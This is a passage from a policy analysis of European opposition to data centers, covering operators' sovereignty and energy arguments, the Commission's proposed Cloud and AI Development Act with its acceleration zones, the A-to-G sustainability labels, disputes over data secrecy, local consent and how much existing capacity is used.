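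Malte Engeler, a lawyer and spokesperson for the German group Nodes of Resistance, rejects large AI models altogether. In the Netzpolitik interview *Widerstand gegen Big Tech*, Engeler argues that they suit authoritarian politics by design, because they need huge, centrally run data centers and project patterns from the past onto the future. The economist Aline Blankertz, interviewed alongside Engeler, suggests refusing to use AI, poisoning its training data and campaigning against data centers. A Swiss group that set up a protest camp near Schaffhausen opposes the tech companies' giant models, which it calls "rocket AI", but sees a use for "bicycle AI", such as some medical systems, according to junge Welt's *Warum machen Sie gegen Rechenzentren mobil?*.

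All these groups can march behind the same banner, but some of their demands conflict:

- **Power supply.** A company that built a wind farm just for its data center would go a long way toward meeting WeMove Europe's demand. Friends of the Earth Ireland objects to "green energy parks" for data centers because they let tech giants take the renewable power.
- **Location.** The Scottish coalition complains that 12 of 16 proposed projects are on greenfield or greenbelt land instead of previously developed sites. The Brick Lane brewery is a previously developed site, and campaigners there want homes.
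- **Ownership.** A European rival to Amazon's cloud would need large buildings too, and people living next to one would hear the same construction noise.
- **The vote.** If a citizens' convention approved new AI data centers, La Quadrature du Net would have had the debate it asked for, while Nodes of Resistance would have lost.

### Whether doubt about need justifies a halt

Doubt about need is not normally a reason to stop someone from building. Cities do not make hotel developers prove that visitors need more rooms, because the developers lose their own money if the rooms stay empty. Data centers are different if they place burdens on other people, for example through grid upgrades or delayed housing. A company's willingness to build then does not show that the project is worthwhile overall. The argument about need therefore depends on these burdens, and permit conditions can deal with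 many of them, for example by requiring the developer to pay for grid works, bring new renewable power or use less water.

Three of the six questions that Thorne and colleagues ask could become permit conditions in this way: environmental harm, renewable supply and household costs. The other three concern the total, which an official deciding on one building cannot judge. In Scotland, developers have proposed more than 20 hyperscale projects that would together need about 5,000 MW, compared with a winter peak of 4,000 MW for the whole country. A single 200 MW project would add only 5% to that peak, so it could look manageable by itself. (Developers will probably drop many of the projects, but an official can't tell that from a single application either.)

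Case-by-case decisions also favor whoever has better lawyers. Gomez says data centers often go to thinly populated areas that have little capacity to resist and where farmers struggle to hire lawyers, according to HeadTopics' *Protestas europeas contra centros de datos*.

A government could limit overall data center growth without a pause, through a cap or a priority list. A pause would give it time to write these rules before developers collect permits under the old ones, as happened with the Microsoft project in Amsterdam. This is a good argument for a short halt where projects already compete for power or water, but not for stopping construction across Europe until the Commission proves that capacity must triple. No forecast of AI demand can prove that, and a region with power and water to spare would gain little by waiting.

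### Whether the data centers would go elsewhere

A pause could also send investment abroad and leave Europe as dependent on American companies as before. When Singapore stopped approving data centers, big operators immediately began announcing projects across the border in Malaysia, according to El HuffPost's *La huella climática de la IA llega al Congreso*. AI training would be the easiest work to move out of Europe, since distance hardly affects it. European businesses would keep renting American cloud services, some from servers farther away. American companies would keep their existing sites, while European competitors could not build large ones.

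The opponents' first answer is that the movement has to be continental, so that companies cannot shift projects from one country to another. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that full grids in the old hubs are already pushing developers elsewhere. But the campaign also asks for local and national moratoriums, which would add to this shift. Even a pause across all of Europe would not stop companies from building in the United States.

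Their second answer is better. If American companies will occupy most of the new space, building it deepens Europe's dependence, and Europe loses little control by waiting. But it gains control only if it uses the time to build an alternative. Thorne and colleagues offer few details of one, and they reject a European copy of the American model. Gomez's group has gone further and argued in the Spanish parliament for "digital degrowth". Lost investment is hardly an objection for people who want less computing. A government that wants a European cloud would have to exempt large public or European-owned sites from the pause, and none of the five proposals in the table does so.

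Conditions short of a pause draw a similar objection. Madrid's regional government, which says the region has 54% of Spain's installed capacity, warned that the Spanish decree would make the sector less competitive. Any restriction may drive some investment away, but how much probably depends on its length and predictability. Investors can plan around a pause that ends on 1 August 2027 much more easily than one that ends when concerns are resolved.

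## The operators' case for building

Data center operators say that a pause would make Europe more dependent on other countries for both computing and energy. In its September report on the protests, DW summed up their reply as saying that data centers "boost digital sovereignty and energy independence", but named no source. The full article, which Formosa Deportiva ran in Spanish, attributes the claim to unnamed supporters of building more data centers, who may not be operators.

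The trade association EUDCA, which represents Google, Microsoft and Amazon as well as smaller local companies, makes the sovereignty argument for building data centers. Its *The European Data Centre Association calls for acceleration of data centre investment* (2025) describes data centers as "inherently sovereign by design", on the grounds that they follow strict European security rules and help Europe control its own digital infrastructure.

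The argument about energy independence is harder to trace. In the same statement, EUDCA wrote of "technological independence", not energy independence, and asked for better access to power. EUDCA (2026) came closer to the energy argument on 3 June, when it signed a declaration with grid operators and the wind, solar, nuclear and storage industries. Its president, Lex Coors, said at the time that data centers "are becoming part of the wider energy system". This is weaker than claiming they support energy independence, since a data center can be part of the energy system and still increase Europe's fuel imports.

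### The sovereignty argument

Put together from several operators' statements, the argument is:

1. Hospitals, banks and governments need computing that is subject to European law.
2. Some of them also need it close by.
3. That takes data centers in Europe, and the main hubs are running out of room.
4. If Europe does not build more, customers will rent computing elsewhere.
5. Blocking data centers therefore makes Europe more dependent.

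Equinix, an American colocation company, said it serves customers in finance, telecommunications, energy, health care and public administration. Its written reply was published with *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* (2026), an investigation by the Dutch research group SOMO. Equinix has more than 10,500 customers worldwide, and none brings in as much as 10% of its revenue.

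Public bodies and regulated industries fear that a foreign government could cut them off. Christian Klein, chief executive of the German software company SAP, asked what would happen if sanctions suddenly blocked data flows across borders. SAP also points out that real-time AI applications work better with servers nearby.

Michiel Eielts, who runs Equinix in the Netherlands and chairs the Dutch Data Center Association, argues that the shortage is already driving customers away. In IO+'s *We are already losing ground* (2026), he says that an AI professor in Amsterdam now does all computing in Finland, and that the chip-machine maker ASML and the travel company Booking are moving IT work to Germany, France and other countries. Finland, Germany and France are all in the EU, so these examples show that the Netherlands is losing customers, not that Europe is.

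German companies argue that Europe as a whole needs to build data centers. In eco's *Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), an alliance of digital infrastructure companies warns that if the EU treats data centers mainly as something to regulate, the computing Europe needs "will be created elsewhere". Euro Security's *Europe's Blind Spot* (2026), a commentary on a legal opinion for the German digital association Bitkom, argues that electricity is about half of a data center's operating costs, so companies build where power is cheap, and manufacturers that rely on the computing may follow them abroad. Bitkom wants data centers to get the same relief on electricity prices as heavy industry.

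The claim that data centers can easily move abroad is hard to reconcile with the claim that they need to be close by. Both are probably true, but of different work. A hospital's patient records have to stay under European law, while a company can train an AI model almost anywhere. If so, the computing most likely to leave matters least to European sovereignty.

Politicians use the argument too. Elisabeth Zehetner, who is responsible for energy in the Austrian government, said Europe could not demand more sovereignty in AI while putting up new obstacles to the infrastructure behind it, ERR reported in an article on Google's Kronstorf site.

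Europe does depend on cloud providers from outside the EU. Karniyevich and Fazlioglu write in *The EU's proposed CADA* that EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has been flat since. Building more data centers might not raise that share, because it fell while companies were building them across Europe.

### The energy argument

Nobody seems to have set out the energy argument in full, but the operators' claims fit together like this:

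1. Operators sign long contracts that get new wind and solar plants built.
2. They can draw less from the grid when power is scarce, so fewer gas plants have to run.
3. Their waste heat can warm homes that would otherwise burn gas.
4. Europe therefore needs less imported fuel.

The conclusion follows only if these savings are larger than the extra fuel that power plants burn to supply the data centers themselves.

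A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular plant, usually wind or solar. Most of a wind farm's cost comes before it sells any power, so its developer has to borrow. Banks lend more readily if a large customer has promised to pay an agreed price for ten or fifteen years. The 100 MW data center in the earlier example uses about 569 GWh a year. A wind farm that produces 30% of its maximum output on average would need a capacity of about 217 MW to generate that much in a year.

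The match is over a whole year, though, not hour by hour. The wind farm feeds the grid only when the wind blows, and the data center draws power all the time, so other plants have to fill the gaps. The eco alliance opposes rules that would in effect make operators buy certificates showing when and where their renewable power was produced. It says few such certificates are on the market and the requirement could raise costs considerably. That may be true, but without evidence of this kind it is hard to tell how much of a data center's electricity is renewable when it is used.

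Rooftop solar panels can supply only a small share of a data center's power. Google plans to put them on the roof of its data center in Kronstorf, where the first phase needs about 150 MW. Even panels covering the entire 50-hectare site would generate only about 10 MW on average.

**Flexible demand.** A data center can draw less power from the grid by delaying work, moving it to another site, or switching to its own batteries and generators. AI training suits delay because a training run can stop for an hour and resume from its last saved state, whereas a payment system has to keep running. Batteries let a data center draw less without interrupting either kind of work. Ordinary backup batteries typically last only minutes, until the diesel generators start, so an operator that wants to help the grid for several hours has to buy much larger ones.

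Utilities have to build enough plants and lines for the few hours of highest demand, so even a little flexibility from data centers can reduce how much they need to build. Agora Energiewende (2026), a think tank, and the consultancy Deloitte calculated that if Europe's data centers operated flexibly for just 120 hours a year, the continent could avoid building 4 GW of extra peak capacity. Gas plants currently provide almost all such capacity. But flexibility mostly shifts when a data center uses electricity and hardly reduces its total use. If the example site cut its draw by 20 MW for those 120 hours, it would take only 2.4 GWh less from the grid, or 0.4% of its yearly consumption.

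The eco alliance concedes that operators cannot freely shift computing work without risking service quality or breaking contracts, especially in colocation, where the building's owner cannot pause the tenants' servers. Equinix could still use batteries, and Eielts says the company has storage that can send power back to the grid.

**Waste heat.** Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat. The cooling system carries it away from the servers, and a heat exchanger can pass it to the water in a district heating network, which supplies many buildings through shared pipes. Air from the servers is usually only about 30 to 40°C, while many older networks need water at 70°C or more, so a heat pump has to raise the temperature, which takes more electricity. Data centers in Scandinavia already supply heat to such networks.

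The example site would give off roughly 569 GWh of heat a year, enough in theory for about 57,000 homes using 10 MWh each. The real number would be far lower, because servers produce heat all year and people mostly need it in winter. Reusing the heat also requires a nearby heating network with enough customers, which is why the eco alliance opposes a general obligation to do so. Many sites with room for a hyperscale data center are in the countryside, where there may be no such network.

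Of the three mechanisms, heat reuse has the most direct link to energy independence, at least where the homes would otherwise burn imported gas. It also depends the most on location.

### Who counts as sovereign

Operators agree that Europe needs more data centers, but they disagree about whose data centers would make it sovereign. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty. The first requires only that providers store and process data on infrastructure in the EU, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). The higher levels are contested because locating a data center in the EU is not enough to meet them.

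International technology companies object that the higher levels shut them out because of where they are headquartered. CCIA Europe's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) calls levels 3 and 4 "closed-market requirements" and proposes technical security tests instead. The association supports tripling capacity but says Europe will achieve this by attracting investment.

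European cloud companies have the opposite worry, and their trade association, CISPE, wanted the law to curb the growing dominance of foreign providers. CISPE's *Put Cloud Sovereignty, Resilience, and Fair Competition at the Heart of CADA* (2026) reports that 25 chief executives wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of the law, in March 2026. The headline of heise's *Cloud* (2026) calls the letter a warning against "sovereignty washing", or passing off a service as sovereign when it is not.

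The law the Commission proposed in June did not satisfy them. Lauwereys (2026) reported in *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech* that CISPE complained most independent European providers could not meet its sovereignty conditions either. The Commission answered that sovereignty depends on a service's technology, not the provider's nationality.

The American and European camps both say that the law would exclude them. Both could be right, because European clouds also run on foreign technology. Eielts, who chairs a national data center association, says that even clouds with a sovereign label use American hardware, software frameworks or AI, and that a truly European alternative would take 10 to 20 years. Eielts has called European digital autonomy a utopia, while the European association promises sovereignty "by design".

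Equinix also declined the city of Amsterdam's request to reserve some of its space for Dutch and European customers. It told SOMO that choosing customers by nationality would go against its neutral business model, and that the city had asked only after granting the permits. Neutrality is a reasonable policy for a landlord, but it means a new Equinix building may add capacity in Europe without adding any for European companies.

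Klein questions the emphasis on buildings and wants Europe to put "code over concrete", by which he means focusing more on AI software and its use in industry. SAP lists the location of data as only one of four parts of sovereignty, along with legal control, independent operation and technical control of the data.

EUDCA expects investment of €176 billion in European data centers between 2026 and 2031. Its secretary general, Michael Winterson, said that "by far the largest share" would come from American companies, according to Techzine's *Europe's data center market booms*.

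### The association's president on gas

Less than three weeks after EUDCA signed the energy declaration, Coors said Europe might need new gas plants to power AI. *Europe must choose between AI and climate goals, data center lobby says* (Giordano, 2026) quotes Coors as saying that "the grid is not ready" and that small nuclear reactors "won't be on time". Coors said the industry remained committed to clean energy, but doubted that batteries and renewables could fill the gap until the mid-2030s. Coors said gas could be a temporary bridge and Europe should "at least open the conversation".

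Coors argued that Europe cannot have competitiveness, sovereignty, sustainability and speed all at once, and that sustainability should give way. Otherwise, Coors said, Europe would have to buy AI from abroad forever, and China would win.

The case for powering data centers with new gas plants is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with energy independence. Europe imports most of its gas, so a new gas plant for a data center would reduce one kind of dependence while increasing another. Using gas only for a short time would do less harm, but investors in a gas plant usually expect it to run for decades.

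The European Commission (2026) counted 14 associations behind the June declaration, none of which specifically represents the gas industry. But Francesco Ciccola of Mitsubishi, which makes gas turbines, expects Europe to change its mind about gas. "Sooner or later there will be a wake-up call for the EU," he says in DeSmog's *Inside the Plot to Cover Europe with Gas-Powered AI Data Centres* (2026).

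### What operators concede about local consent

Operators used to treat planning permission largely as a formality. By 2025, people at a big industry congress saw it as a serious risk of delay, according to STL Partners' *Five things we learned at Datacloud Global Congress 2025*. Dominic Ward, chief executive of the operator Verne, says there is "no hiding" for the industry any more, The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports. In the same article, Equinix's Eulalia Flo concedes that policy is tightening in some markets but sees no structural limit on growth.

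Some of the industry's own advisers criticize how it deals with the public. Rose Weinschenk of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, says in Computer Weekly's *The great datacentre backlash* (2026) that communities were open to data centers at first but lost trust because companies were secretive, gave them no reliable way to respond and sometimes hid behind shell companies. Weinschenk also thinks campaigners spread false information. Carl Walker of the engineering consultancy Hoare Lea considers most local campaigns well informed, but says the wider public knows little about data centers because nobody takes the time to explain them.

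Eielts claims to understand people's concerns about space, water and pollution but considers them out of proportion. Eielts says Dutch data centers take up about a tenth as much land as logistics warehouses, use less water than the printing industry, and consume under 3% of the country's energy. Their share of electricity must be higher, because "energy" includes fuel for cars and heating. National totals are also of little use for judging the effect on a town where one project would take most of the spare land or grid capacity.

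EUDCA (2026) accepts that permit procedures should "respect local communities", as long as they also allow data centers to be built on time. It does not say what should happen when a community refuses. Most of these concessions involve explaining projects earlier and more openly. That might have helped in Kilmeaden, where some residents did not know what a data center was, but it would not have satisfied the mayor of Étrechet, who resigned because the village had no say in the decision.

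## The European Commission's case for faster permits and published ratings

The European Commission agrees with operators that Europe needs far more data centers, and with opponents that uncontrolled growth would strain power and water supplies. It wants data centers built quickly under common rules, with faster permits under the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and public grades for large ones under a rating scheme it presented on 21 September.

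### Why the Commission wants both

The European Commission argues in CADA, which commissioner Henna Virkkunen oversees, that a shortage of data centers forces European companies to rely on foreign cloud providers for important work. Most capacity is in a few hubs, so companies elsewhere in the EU face higher costs and longer delays. Permit procedures and sustainability requirements also differ between countries, and the Commission wants common rules to avoid "a race to the bottom".

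Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended the wider package of technology laws as a matter of independence. She said the aim was to protect Europe's citizens and interests and let Europe decide for itself, according to The Brussels Times.

The Commission expects data centers to bring jobs and help modernize the energy system "if properly managed", but warns that they could strain energy supplies and damage the environment if they are not. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for competition and the green transition, made a similar point about the ratings. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) quotes her as saying that tripling capacity "cannot mean tripling the pressure on our grids, our water and our energy bills."

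A week earlier, Ribera had called for regulation to prevent higher electricity prices and public opposition to data centers, according to El Español's *Ribera aboga por regular los centros de datos* (2026). She, at least, sees the rules partly as a way to contain the backlash.

### How an acceleration zone would work

CADA's main tool is the data center acceleration zone, an area where the authorities do much of the permitting before any developer applies. Under the bill as proposed, the process would go roughly like this:

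1. Within six months of the law taking effect, every country where companies are adding data center capacity designates at least one zone. It has to consider grid capacity, network connections, nearby uses for waste heat and environmental impact, with a preference for previously developed land.
2. The government works out how much energy the zone will need, and grid operators take this into account in their plans.
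3. Authorities carry out the environmental assessments and planning procedures for the zone as a whole.
4. They issue an "aggregated baseline permit", which covers the permits that data centers there commonly need.
5. A developer applies only for what the baseline permit leaves out. A single information point helps it deal with the various authorities.
6. The authorities decide within 12 months of receiving a complete application.

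Most of the time saved would come from steps 3 and 4, because authorities would assess the zone once instead of starting again with each building. But officials assessing a whole zone may not know how a future data center will be cooled or how many diesel generators it will have. Presumably for this reason, the bill leaves "installation-specific permits" out of the baseline permit. It does not list them, so each country would have to decide which permits count as installation-specific.

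The deadline is also hard to enforce. The 12 months start only when the application is complete, developers and officials can argue about whether it is, and the bill sets no penalty for a late decision.

Euronews (2026) reported that the 12-month limit would also apply to "strategic projects" outside the zones, but the bill applies it only to projects inside them. For data centers in general, the aim is that by 2030 operators can get all their permits in less than 18 months, according to *EU tech sovereignty package implications*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

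Projects in the zones would get further advantages from a separate bill on environmental assessments, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. The European Commission's *Toolbox for strategic sectors or categories* (2025), an annex to that bill, sets them out:

- **Public interest.** Authorities may treat a project as being of overriding public interest when they apply nature and water protection law, provided it meets the conditions in that law.
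- **Tacit approval.** If an authority does not reply in time, an intermediate step in the procedure counts as approved.
- **Faster courts.** Judges hear disputes about the project on the fastest track that national law allows.

Tacit approval would have wide exceptions. It would not apply to the final decision, to any project that needs an environmental impact assessment, or in countries whose law does not recognize it. Google's sites in Finland needed environmental impact assessments, so tacit approval would probably not have helped them. It may help smaller projects more.

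### Land, power and money

CADA would require national, regional and local planners to "consider" making room for data centers in their plans, but it would not require them to set aside land. Governments would also have to share planning data with operators and stop companies from reserving space or power in a zone just to keep rivals out.

Power is the harder problem because in the old hubs a grid connection can take far longer than construction. The baseline permit would not cover the connection, and the bill sets no deadline for one. It relies instead on planning, so that grid operators can start strengthening the network before developers apply. The Commission also wants governments to remove barriers to power purchase agreements and make flexible connections easier. With a flexible connection, a site typically gets power sooner but has to draw less when the grid is busy.

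These measures are sensible but will be slow to take effect. New power lines take years to build, so at first a zone would help mainly where the grid already has spare capacity. Elsewhere, a developer could get a permit within a year and then wait several more years for electricity.

Public money would go to strategic projects, which the Commission would select through open calls. A project would have to meet at least two of five criteria:

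- It supports essential public services, such as research, health care or security.
- It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- It helps keep the electricity grid stable.
- It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
- It relieves a major local shortage of computing and contributes significantly to the local economy.

National governments could subsidize these projects within the EU's state aid rules, and EU programs would support them too. How much the EU could offer depends largely on its budget for 2028 to 2034.

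Sustainability is only one of the five criteria. A data center that served hospitals and used European servers could qualify without being unusually efficient. None of the criteria concerns who owns the data center.

### Where the bills stand

CADA is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on a text before it becomes law, and both can change any of these provisions.

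Even a quick agreement would probably come too late to triple capacity by 2030, the date in the Commission's impact assessment. If the law took effect in mid-2027, countries would have until about the end of that year to designate their zones. They would then need time to prepare the baseline permits, and developers could wait up to a year for a decision. Construction would take another year or two, so few buildings would open before 2030.

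The bill on environmental assessments is further along, and by November 2026 Parliament and the Council were negotiating a final text, according to BILL's *Speeding-up environmental assessments*, an automated legislative tracker. Emma Wiesner, the member of Parliament steering the bill, had proposed deleting the toolbox. A senior official objected that speeding up every project equally was unrealistic and could jeopardize the truly strategic ones, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*. Without the toolbox, data centers in acceleration zones would keep the 12-month limit but lose the advantages listed above.

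The EEB, a European network of environmental groups, warns in its *Letter to ambassadors on the Regulation on speeding up environmental assessments* (2026) that rigid deadlines for authorities without extra staff or funding could lead to "mass project refusals" and further delays. This is plausible, because an official who runs out of time to assess a complicated project may find it safer to refuse it than to approve it.

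### The A-to-G labels

The rating scheme covers data centers with an IT load of at least 500 kW, which is small compared with the 100 MW example used earlier. Mereu counts about 770 sites and lists five measures: energy use, water use, waste heat reuse, clean energy generation and grid flexibility.

The label gives letter grades only for energy and water. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a law firm's account of the July draft, explains that these grades depend on power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE). The label also shows the other measures and the site's energy source. There is no overall grade, so a site could have an A for energy and an F for water.

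Separate grades are useful because operators can often reduce electricity use by using more water, or the reverse, and a single score could hide that choice. For example, a site that cools by evaporating water needs less electricity but more water.

In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a March draft, the example site would get a B for energy.

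The July draft made the water grade stricter by counting all fresh water, including water from rivers and wells, instead of only drinking water as the March draft had. An operator could no longer improve its grade by pumping from a river instead of using the public supply.

Industry groups complain that the same thresholds apply everywhere, regardless of climate or water shortages. They have a point, because a data center in Finland can use cold outside air for much of the year and one in Aragon cannot. But the European Commission (2026) presented the scheme as a way to compare data centers in the same region. Operators would also have to disclose how their water use relates to local water stress, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU plans transparency rating system for growing data centre sector* (2026).

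An EU database would generate the labels each year from figures that operators submit. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Smaller and planned data centers could take part voluntarily, while sites used for defense and civil protection would be exempt.

Parliament and the Council had two months from 21 September to object to the scheme but could not amend it, according to Eunews' *The EU has set out a plan to limit the environmental impact* (2026). The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028. According to Linklaters, the review may consider auditing some of the reported data, which suggests that nobody will have to audit the figures behind the first labels. It may also consider measuring the efficiency of the servers themselves, which could help because PUE does not count the energy idle servers use as waste.

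A bad grade carries no penalty. In the CADA proposal, the Commission concedes that the existing energy efficiency law gives operators no incentive to improve other than transparency and reputation. Linklaters expects the label to matter more over time, because lenders and public buyers could use it to choose between data centers. Governments that set sustainability requirements in acceleration zones would have to use the EU's indicators, but CADA does not require them to set a minimum grade or any other level of performance.

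### The proposed minimum standards

The Commission is also preparing minimum standards, which would be binding. According to Mereu, the proposed limits are:

- **Energy.** Existing data centers would need a PUE below 1.5 by 2030. New ones would need a design PUE below 1.3, and an actual PUE below 1.4 within three years of starting operation.
- **Water.** WUE could be no higher than 0.4 by 2030.
- **Renewable power.** Data centers would have to use 100% renewable energy by 2030, although operators might be able to meet this requirement with certificates bought to cover the whole year.

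The example site's water limit would be about 190,000 cubic meters a year. The energy limit for new sites is not very strict. A design that would earn only a C could pass, and the Netherlands already requires new data centers to have a PUE of 1.2 or less.

A public consultation on the standards runs until 14 December 2026. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), on an EU website, gives the second quarter of 2027 as the date for the Commission's legislative proposal, which Parliament and the Council would still have to approve. Mereu writes instead that the standards should become binding in that quarter. The study meant to support the proposal began in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so the Commission plans to propose the standards before the study ends.

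The standards would help only a little with Ribera's promise about the grid. If every data center in the EU improved its PUE from 1.5 to 1.3, three times as much computing would still use 2.6 times as much electricity. Better locations and more flexible demand could ease the pressure on the grid further, but efficiency limits do not cap total consumption. The promise about water is easier to keep because some cooling systems use hardly any water. If the average WUE fell by two thirds, three times as much computing would use no more water than today.

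### What the labels would not reveal

The main objection to the ratings is that they would leave the most important figures secret. Since 2024, operators of data centers above 500 kW have had to report to the EU database, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. The public cannot see the figures for individual sites.

In April 2026 Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, reported how the data came to be confidential. Nico Schmidt, one of its reporters, described the findings in *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026). When the Commission consulted the public on the reporting rules, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed an article that would keep all the submitted information confidential. The final law contained it almost word for word, with one typo corrected. Legal scholars told Schmidt that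 such a blanket exclusion conflicted with existing law on access to information. The Commission later urged national authorities not to release the data. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to end the secrecy.

The Commission gave Schmidt no on-the-record explanation. Schmidt learned in private conversations that officials worried operators would stop reporting if the data became public. Schmidt argued that reporting is already compulsory, so the Commission should enforce the law instead of giving in to operators who might break it. National authorities told Schmidt of very few enforcement cases.

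The Netherlands published the reports it received, which provides some evidence on the Commission's worry. Leitmotiv, the Dutch group that supported the Amsterdam occupation, estimates that about 160 Dutch data centers had to report for 2024 and that 104 did, or about 65%. Across the EU, where most of the data stay secret, only about half of the 770 sites reported in 2026, a Commission official told journalists. So reporting is poor even with secrecy, and publication does not seem to have made it much worse. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and many of the Dutch reports left out essential information. Together, the Dutch reports covered less than 1 TWh of electricity, about a fifth of what the national statistics office says data centers used.

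Even the figure of 770 may be too low. The Dutch reports and the roughly 300 sites in Germany's new register add up to more than half of it, and the other 25 member states have data centers too. Either the national lists include sites that the Commission does not count, or the Commission does not know about some sites that should be reporting.

The labels would make some of this information public:

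| Information about a data center | Would the scheme make it public? |
|---|---|
| Energy and water efficiency | Yes, graded A to G |
| Energy source, new clean capacity, grid flexibility, readiness to reuse heat | Yes, but ungraded |
| Water use in relation to local water stress | Yes, but ungraded |
| Total electricity use | No |
| Total water use | Apparently not |

The missing totals matter because efficiency is a ratio, so a large data center can earn a top rating and still take far more of a town's water than a smaller, badly rated one. A data center ten times as large as the example site, with a WUE of 0.1, which earns an A, would use as much water as the example site would at a WUE of 1.0, just short of the worst grade.

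Residents could still use the label to work out the most water a site could use in a year. If they knew the site's IT load from its planning documents, they could multiply it by 8,760 hours and by the highest WUE its grade allows. This wouldn't work for a G, which has no upper limit. However, most data centers would get a label only once they were running, too late for the town to refuse permission.

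Jutta Paulus, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the scheme a step in the right direction and said companies should no longer be able to treat their electricity and water consumption as a trade secret, Eunews reported. The label would show neither figure, so it would go only a short way toward the disclosure she wants.

Germany has gone further than the EU, but its data is incomplete. In August 2026 the government launched a public register of the energy and water consumption of operating data centers. It includes about 300 sites, although the government estimates that the country has around 2,000, according to a DW report in Último Segundo. Some of the missing sites may be too small to have to report. But Werner Neumann of the environmental group BUND said that some companies had reported their smaller projects and left out the large ones.

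The register also does not cover planned data centers, which are usually the ones residents want to know about. Volunteers are trying to fill this gap with Heisse Luft ("Hot Air"), an online map of planned data centers across Germany, which they update daily with information from local communities. Tiziana von Witzleben, a co-founder, said the information should already be available. She thinks the government may lack the capacity to collect it, but that companies such as Google and Amazon are also deliberately secretive because they expect protests.

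A bill that went to the German parliament in September would let data center operators classify their water and electricity consumption as trade secrets. Tara Merk, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, expects such secrecy to make neighbors more hostile to data centers and expansion more difficult. If she is right, the bill would hinder the fast construction that both the German government and the Commission want.

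### What say a town would keep

The other main objection is about local consent. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, told The Brussels Times that the Commission's plans would probably lead to more data centers "with little to no consideration of people's local preferences".

CADA would move much of the local debate to an earlier stage. Residents can now usually respond to a particular project. In an acceleration zone, authorities would settle many general questions before a developer applied, perhaps before anyone knew which company was coming. Residents who first heard of a project when the developer applied could find the main decision already made.

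The separate bill on environmental assessments could also limit court challenges. It would let countries bar arguments that opponents had not raised during the approval process, according to McCann FitzGerald's *The EU’s proposal on accelerating environmental assessments*. The bar would apply only if the authorities had made the necessary information available in time. Such a bar is reasonable only if residents understand what is going on, and some residents in Kilmeaden did not at first.

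Readers have to infer the Commission's reply from the two bills. Governments would have to involve local authorities when choosing zones. Environmental assessments would still take place, and final decisions would be explicit and public. Local communities would keep their usual rights of defense even in faster court cases. Zones could also prevent some disputes by steering developers toward previously developed land and places with enough grid capacity.

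This addresses the criticism that local authorities would have no role, but the bill gives a town no veto over a zone. The council of a village like Étrechet would be entitled to take part in discussions about a zone, and the national government could then approve it over the council's objections.

The bill offers residents even less. One possible task of the single information point would be to inform the public "with the aim of increasing public acceptance of the data centre project". Residents might learn more about a project this way, but the stated aim is to persuade them rather than consult them. The Commission is also negotiating an agreement on data centers with operators, grid operators, energy suppliers and public authorities. Eunews does not mention residents' groups among the parties.

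Salvatore d'Ambrosio proposed in *AI Policy Bulletin* in November 2026 that host towns should get a voice and a share of the benefits. CADA gives them a limited voice through the local authorities but guarantees no share of the benefits. Its closest provision is the fifth criterion for strategic projects, which includes a significant contribution to the local economy, but a developer can qualify without meeting that criterion by meeting two of the others.

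## Whether Europe needs the capacity and would control it

The Commission and the operators ask towns to accept data centers for the sake of Europe's independence. That is a good reason only if Europe needs more capacity than it has and the new data centers would give Europeans more control over their computing.

### How full the existing data centers are

Max Schulze, director of Leitmotiv, says Germany uses only 35% of its data center capacity and the Netherlands about 30%. He sees this as a reason not to build more.

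A site with 100 MW of IT capacity could accurately be described as 95%, 60% or 40% used, depending on the measure. Customers might have rented 95 MW but installed servers that need at most 60 MW and draw 40 MW on average. The processors in those servers might be busy a third of the time.

Leitmotiv's dashboard of Dutch operators' reports, *Data Center Transparency*, measures installed equipment. It divides the power capacity allocated to IT equipment by the total power reserved for the buildings. The result does not show how much electricity the sites draw, how busy the servers are or whether a customer has already rented the empty space.

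The group has published several versions of the Dutch figure. *Die Rechenzentrumsstrategie sollte sich die Schaffung von wettbewerbsfähiger Rechenleistung „Made in Germany“* (2025), a submission to the German government, put it at 40%, or 360 of 900 MW. Leitmotiv's *Toward our digital future* says two thirds of the connection capacity is unused and IT equipment fills only a third of the space. Co-founder Christiaan van Veen also gave a figure of one third in the interview with Jahangir.

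The German figure has a weaker basis. Leitmotiv had no German data for its 2025 submission and assumed that Germany was like the Netherlands because similar companies operate in both countries. Schulze's 35% may come from Germany's new public register, which omits most German sites.

A rough check against electricity statistics suggests that both figures are too low. Dutch data centers used 5,100 GWh in 2024, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity*. Equipment drawing 360 MW all year, plus 40% for overheads, would have used only about 4,400 GWh. So either the Dutch had more than 360 MW of equipment in use, or they have more than 900 MW of capacity. The second is quite possible, since Leitmotiv estimates that Microsoft alone holds about 548 MW of Dutch grid capacity.

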